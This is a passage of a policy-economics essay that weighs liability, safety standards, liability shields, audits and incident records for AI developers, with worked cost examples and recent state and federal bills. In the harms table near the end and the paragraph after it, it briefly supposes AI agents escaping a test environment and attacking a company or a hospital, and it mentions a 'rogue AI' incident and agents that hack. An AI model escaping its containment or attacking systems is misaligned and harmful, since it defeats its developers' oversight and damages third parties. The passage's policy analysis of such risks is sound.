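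Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects to both models. In the second, the regulator could require the ideal level of care, so there is no reason to have liability. Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly awarding too little. If all firms are equally rich and courts double the damages because victims sue only half the time, the best policy is either liability or regulation, but never both.

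Schmitz finds that liability and a minimum safety standard are both useful when firms differ in wealth, because the standard controls poor firms and liability controls rich ones. A regulator that could see each firm's wealth might apply the standard only to poor firms, although Schmitz notes that this might violate the right to equal treatment. California does nearly the opposite by placing heavier duties on the AI developers with the most revenue, which are best able to pay damages. This makes sense if the richest companies build the most dangerous models, but it neglects startups with dangerous models and little money.

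### Precautions a regulator can't see

Those models assume that a regulator can check every precaution a firm takes. Segerson (1986), in *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy*, considers a hazardous waste landfill. Anyone can inspect how its owners built it, but nobody can easily check how carefully the staff handle waste day to day. In her model, the regulator sets the visible precaution, and liability gives the firm an incentive to take the hidden one.

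This combination is never worse than liability alone, because the regulator could always set the visible precaution at the level the firm would have chosen. It is no better if the firm doesn't mind risk and pays for all the harm, since full liability is then enough. Regulation alone is never best when the hidden precaution matters, and stricter construction standards don't make up for careless handling. Segerson concluded that excusing firms that comply with regulations from liability would be inefficient. But she saw a case for limiting liability where a firm dislikes risk, because full liability then exposes it to more risk than it needs as an incentive.

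Segerson left out bankruptcy and the difficulty of proving causation. The model in Bhole and Wagner (2008), *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, is closer to the case of AI. A firm can take care in ways a regulator can observe and in ways it can't, and a court may or may not make the firm pay for the harm it causes. They find that using regulation and strict liability together can make society better off even if the firm could pay every judgment.

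A court might try to correct for the uncertainty by multiplying damages, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. Bhole and Wagner find that using liability and rules together can still help, provided society loses something when the firm expects to pay more in damages, as it might if larger claims led to more spending on lawyers. Under that condition, allowing multipliers strengthens the case for using both.

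The two-task example shows how liability and measured rules can complement each other. Suppose victims of a stolen model always recover their losses, perhaps because the theft makes the news, but victims of dangers that testing would have caught recover only 20 percent of theirs. Then a unit of testing is worth $4.8 million to the developer and a unit of security is worth $10 million. The developer does 10 units of security and no testing, because even one unit of testing would add $5 million to the cost of its security work. The total is $150 million.

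If the regulator requires 4 units of testing, the developer cuts security to 8 units and the total falls to $144 million, the lowest possible. The regulator needs to know only the right amount of testing, because liability then leads the developer to choose the right amount of security. This depends on the regulator being able to measure testing, the precaution that liability failed to reward.

### One test, several uses

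AI is more likely to fit the earlier case, in which victims recover for all the harm tied to testing but only 20 percent of the harm tied to security. Liability alone then gives a total of $154.7 million, with 6.7 units of testing and 2.7 of security.

Requiring 4 units of testing now changes nothing, because the developer already does more. Requiring 10 cuts security to one unit and raises the total to $165.5 million. A bonus of $2 million per unit of testing has a similar effect and raises the total to $162.7 million. The formula for the best bonus gives minus $2 million, a charge on each unit of testing. That would lower the total to $152 million, but a regulator seems unlikely to fine a company for testing too much.

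The regulator could also use the same test to grant a liability shield. If a developer with 4 units of testing can't be sued at all, it does exactly 4 units of testing and 3 of security, and the total is $156.5 million. Harm rises from $120 million to $138 million.

A narrower shield does better. If the same 4 units of testing protect the developer only from suits over harm that testing prevents, the developer still pays for a fifth of the harm done with stolen models. It then does 4 units of each task, and the total is $152 million, which is better than under liability alone. The shield helps because liability had been drawing too many engineers into testing. Requiring any amount of testing between about 1.3 and 6.7 units would also be better than liability alone.

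This result favors shields partly because testing is the only precaution in the example that affects the shielded harm. If the developer could also reduce that harm by watching for suspicious customers, and the standard didn't mention it, the developer would have less reason to keep watching. The value of a narrow shield therefore depends on which precautions the standard lists.

Measurements can also help victims prove their cases. Suppose a law requires developers to log who has access to their models and to report thefts, and this raises the recovery rate for security-related harm from 20 to 60 percent. A unit of security is then worth 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 to the developer, the same as a unit of testing. The developer does 5.3 units of each, and the total falls to $146.7 million. The law is worth having if the records cost less than $8 million. The developer wouldn't keep them voluntarily,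 because they would increase what it pays in damages.

| Use of measurement, with full recovery for testing and 20% for security | Testing (*m*) | Security (*u*) | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (liability alone) | 6.7 | 2.7 | 120 | 154.7 |
| Minimum of 4 units of testing | 6.7 | 2.7 | 120 | 154.7 |
| Minimum of 10 units of testing | 10 | 1 | 110 | 165.5 |
| Bonus of 2 per unit of testing | 9.3 | 1.3 | 112 | 162.7 |
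| Full shield for 4 units of testing | 4 | 3 | 138 | 156.5 |
| Shield for testing-related harm only, for 4 units | 4 | 4 | 128 | 152 |
| Records that raise recovery for security to 60% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 104 | 146.7 |

Better records work well here because they strengthen the incentive that was too weak, while the bonus strengthens one that was already strong enough. Better records wouldn't help if they only made suits over testing easier to win, since victims already win all of those.

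### The case for shields

The main economic argument for liability shields is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from entering a market or inventing things. This is a serious loss when the public gains more from an invention than the inventor does.

Suppose a medical AI system would earn its developer $10 million, bring patients another $20 million in benefits they don't pay for, and cause $5 million in expected harm even with every sensible precaution. A developer that had to pay for only that harm would still release the system. But if courts also blamed it for illnesses it didn't cause, it might expect to pay $12 million and decide not to release the system, and society would lose $25 million in net benefits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a regulator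 could learn something in advance about how risky firms are and set standards accordingly. Meeting those standards should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce the penalties.

The argument depends on the regulator's ability to judge the risk in advance, which is very doubtful for frontier AI. Reducing errors in court would also help, without weakening any incentive. Better records might achieve this, since courts can use the same log to confirm one patient's claim and to establish that the system did not cause another's illness.

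*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer for oversight. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models, but would still have to obey consumer-protection and civil-rights laws.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas several private bodies could try different approaches and compete. These bodies would oversee whole companies instead of single models, since companies now change their models almost every week. He lists precautions that only a developer can take, such as checking training data for security weaknesses, making models' safeguards harder to get around, and watching for illicit requests. A body that worked with several developers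 could also pass safety methods between them, which antitrust law might prevent the developers from doing directly.

This is closer to the narrow shield in the table than to the full one, because developers would remain liable for harm unrelated to customers' misuse. It also covers more than test scores. But a developer would gain little from a new precaution against misuse until its certifier adopted it. Ball hopes competition will encourage certifiers to improve their standards, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Weil replies that supervising the certifiers would take a public body with technical expertise. If the government had one, there would be less reason to hand the work to private bodies.

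Illinois considered a much cruder liability shield in the spring of 2026. Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers from liability for very large harms if they published detailed safety and transparency plans and didn't act intentionally or recklessly. Such harms included deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it wanted consistent safety rules across states. Anthropic opposed it, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

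The billion-dollar threshold could even discourage a developer from limiting the damage. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing a $5 billion accident that injures nobody, and a monitoring system would limit the damage to $900 million. Without the shield, the system would reduce the developer's expected damages by $82 million. With the shield, the developer would pay nothing for the $5 billion accident but would be liable for the $900 million one, so the system would raise its expected damages from zero to $18 million. A court might find it reckless to refuse such a system, but the victims would have to prove what the developer knew.

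The bill would also have removed liability in the range where it works best, since the largest developers could pay for a $5 billion accident. OpenAI could argue that published plans improve safety too, which is true if people outside the company read and act on them. But the plans wouldn't replace the incentive liability gives developers to do more than they promised.

### Audits that help in court

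An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let developers avoid tort liability by meeting the standards of a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session. The legislature then passed a different version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in judging AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Missing one of those standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The office of Sen. McNerney,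 the bill's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework and says it takes effect on January 1.

This probably changes the law less than the early version would have. Weil and Arnold pointed out in 2025 that a company sued for negligence can already argue that following good practice shows reasonable care. But juries may give more weight to an audit that a statute names. The text also refers to whether an audit was "performed", not to its result, so a victim's lawyer could presumably use a bad audit just as a developer would use a good one. That might make developers reluctant to order an honest audit.

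The law partly guards against the conflict of interest that Weil fears. Auditors may charge developers market rates, but they can't accept payment that depends on the result, and the agency must have procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their work. But a developer can still choose its auditor, and unlike an insurer, the auditor doesn't have to pay for the harm if its judgment is wrong.

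Weil describes a pilot program that Connecticut adopted in the spring of 2026. The state may approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates will help companies in court without protecting them completely. The effect on safety depends on how much the certificates help. If a certificate is usually enough to win a case, it works much like a full liability shield, and developers have little incentive to address anything the certifier doesn't check.

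The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Because the audits would be mandatory rather than part of a trade, they could work as a minimum alongside liability. The main weakness is again that developers would choose and pay their auditors.

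### Records and incident reports

Publishing information doesn't by itself make anyone pay for harm. Weil and Arnold compare this with climate change, where fossil fuel companies haven't changed course even though the basic science has been clear for decades. They think reports and outside evaluations are useful mainly for helping regulators write rules, companies divide responsibility by contract, and victims win lawsuits.

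Incident reports help victims only if victims can use them. Illinois's Senate Bill 3261, which Anthropic supported over the liability shield, would require developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. If those reports stayed confidential, the attorney general could act on them, but a company attacked with a stolen model might never learn of the theft. A law meant to help victims recover damages would have to require notice to likely victims, or at least let courts see the reports.

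The contents of the records also matter. A log of every conversation helps a patient who was harmed by following bad advice, but she could often prove her case without it. Someone harmed by a stolen model needs evidence of the theft and a way to identify the model the attacker used. Reporting duties would help little with open-weight models, because the developer has no record of their use.

After the breach of Hugging Face, both approaches came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley wanted to hold AI developers to the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about what AI systems can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. The hearing ended without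 agreement on what to do next, but the two requests complement each other, because people can't sue over incidents they don't know about.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy soon announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. This test of reasonable care has the same weakness as negligence, because courts can judge some safeguards more easily than others. But the "had reason to know" standard is useful because developers couldn't avoid liability simply by not testing their agents.

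An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. This would settle whether products liability covers software, although liability for design defects might remain close to negligence. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported two more Democratic proposals on October 7, a House draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers and a Senate framework for catastrophic risks. If Congress adopted both, it would use liability for ordinary harm and rules for catastrophes, which is roughly how Shavell thought society had divided risks in 1984.

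### Harm that cannot be undone

A rule that costs more than the harm it prevents can still be worth having if the harm is irreparable. The $2 million bonus for testing lowers harm by $8 million and costs an extra $16 million in effort, so a regulator who weighted a dollar of harm more than twice as heavily as a dollar of effort would prefer it to liability alone.

But the bonus also cuts security work from 2.7 units to 1.3. If testing prevents ordinary accidents and security prevents the theft of a model that could help make a pathogen, the bonus makes the irreparable harm more likely. A regulator worried about such harm should measure the work that prevents it, even if the measure is crude. Suppose inspectors can check enough of the security work to enforce a minimum of 5 units. The developer then does 5.5 units of testing, harm falls to $106 million, and the total is $147.4 million, nearly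 as good as with the records.

D'Antoni and Tabbach's *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also finds that the best policy may combine negligence liability with regulation. In its model, potential victims can limit their exposure to a danger, and compensation is incomplete, as it is for death or serious injury. Under these conditions, negligence liability alone is inefficient.

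Records are also less useful for catastrophes. They improve safety through liability only if the developer expects to pay for the harm, so they add little if the harm would bankrupt the developer anyway. The best argument for recording near misses is that the records warn regulators and other developers, who can act before a catastrophe happens.

The example omits several other things that could change the ranking. It has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals who copy each other's safety methods or race to release models. It also leaves out the cost of inspectors, auditors and lawyers. Finally, it assumes that the regulator knows how much testing is enough, which favors both the minimum and the narrow shield.

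### Choosing for each kind of harm

One developer can cause very different kinds of harm, so a legislature should choose its instruments separately for each kind. The choice depends mostly on four facts about the harm.

The choice between liability and rules depends partly on whether a typical victim could find out which system hurt her and show that it made a difference. If she could, strict liability with ordinary damages is a good starting point. If she would need better evidence, the developer should have to keep and disclose it. If no evidence would be enough, or the law doesn't recognize the loss, liability won't provide the incentive and a rule will have to. Weak proof isn't a good reason to abolish liability, though. Michel, Romano and Zannini (2017) argue in *Joint Use of Liability and Regulation in Environmental Law* that liability and regulation belong together when causes are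 uncertain and regulators are short-sighted, as they think is common with pollution.

The right mix of liability and rules depends on whether the developer could pay for the harm after a disaster, when its market value may have collapsed, so it will differ between Alphabet and a startup even for the same model. If the developer could pay, policymakers should leave liability intact. If it couldn't, they should require insurance up to the amount insurers will sell and set minimum standards for harm beyond that. Those standards are especially important for precautions that limit the damage, since a developer facing bankruptcy either way has no reason to take them.

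Liability alone is acceptable for harm that money could fully compensate. For any other harm, some rule has to apply before the developer trains or releases the system. A regulator should then be more willing to accept a wasteful standard, but should make sure it covers the precautions that matter for that harm.

The right combination depends partly on whether a smaller harm that someone could sue over is likely to come before a catastrophe. If so, incident reports will be valuable, and punitive damages like those Weil proposes might add an incentive if the law allowed them. If a catastrophe could come without warning, neither incident reports nor punitive damages can be the main protection.

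Applied to some of the harms discussed so far, the answers look like this:

| Harm | Proof | Can the developer pay? | Reversible? | Warning cases? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent loses a customer's money | Usually possible from logs | Usually | Yes | Frequent small losses | Liability, with insurance for poor developers |
| Thieves use a stolen model for fraud | Rare without records | Large developers can | Mostly | Likely | Security records and theft reports, then liability |
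| Agents break out of a test and attack a company | Possible if the developer reports it | Depends on the target | Depends on the target | The attack may itself be one | Liability, mandatory reporting and a minimum standard for isolating tests |
| A model helps to make a pathogen | Uncertain | No | No | Uncertain | Standards before release, with liability on top |
| False news stories swing an election | No individual loss to prove | Doesn't arise | No | Possible, but nobody could sue | Rules, where free-speech law permits them |

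The entry for isolating tests is the least certain. An agent that escapes its test environment might do $5 million of damage to a website or shut down a hospital, and nobody knows in advance which. A developer can pay for the website damage but can't undo a hospital shutdown, so the minimum standard for isolation has to be strict enough to guard against the shutdown.

Before adding a measured rule, a regulator should check whether liability already rewards the same precaution. If users can easily sue over poor testing, inspectors will probably do more good by examining how the developer protects its models from theft. Compliance with a rule should count as evidence of care, but courts should still be able to consider precautions the rule doesn't cover.

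These choices will need revising as evidence improves. If investigators found a reliable way to tell which stolen model a criminal had used, more victims could sue, and regulators could relax the security minimum somewhat. Similarly, the regulator in Shavell's analysis could lower its standard when lawsuits became more likely.
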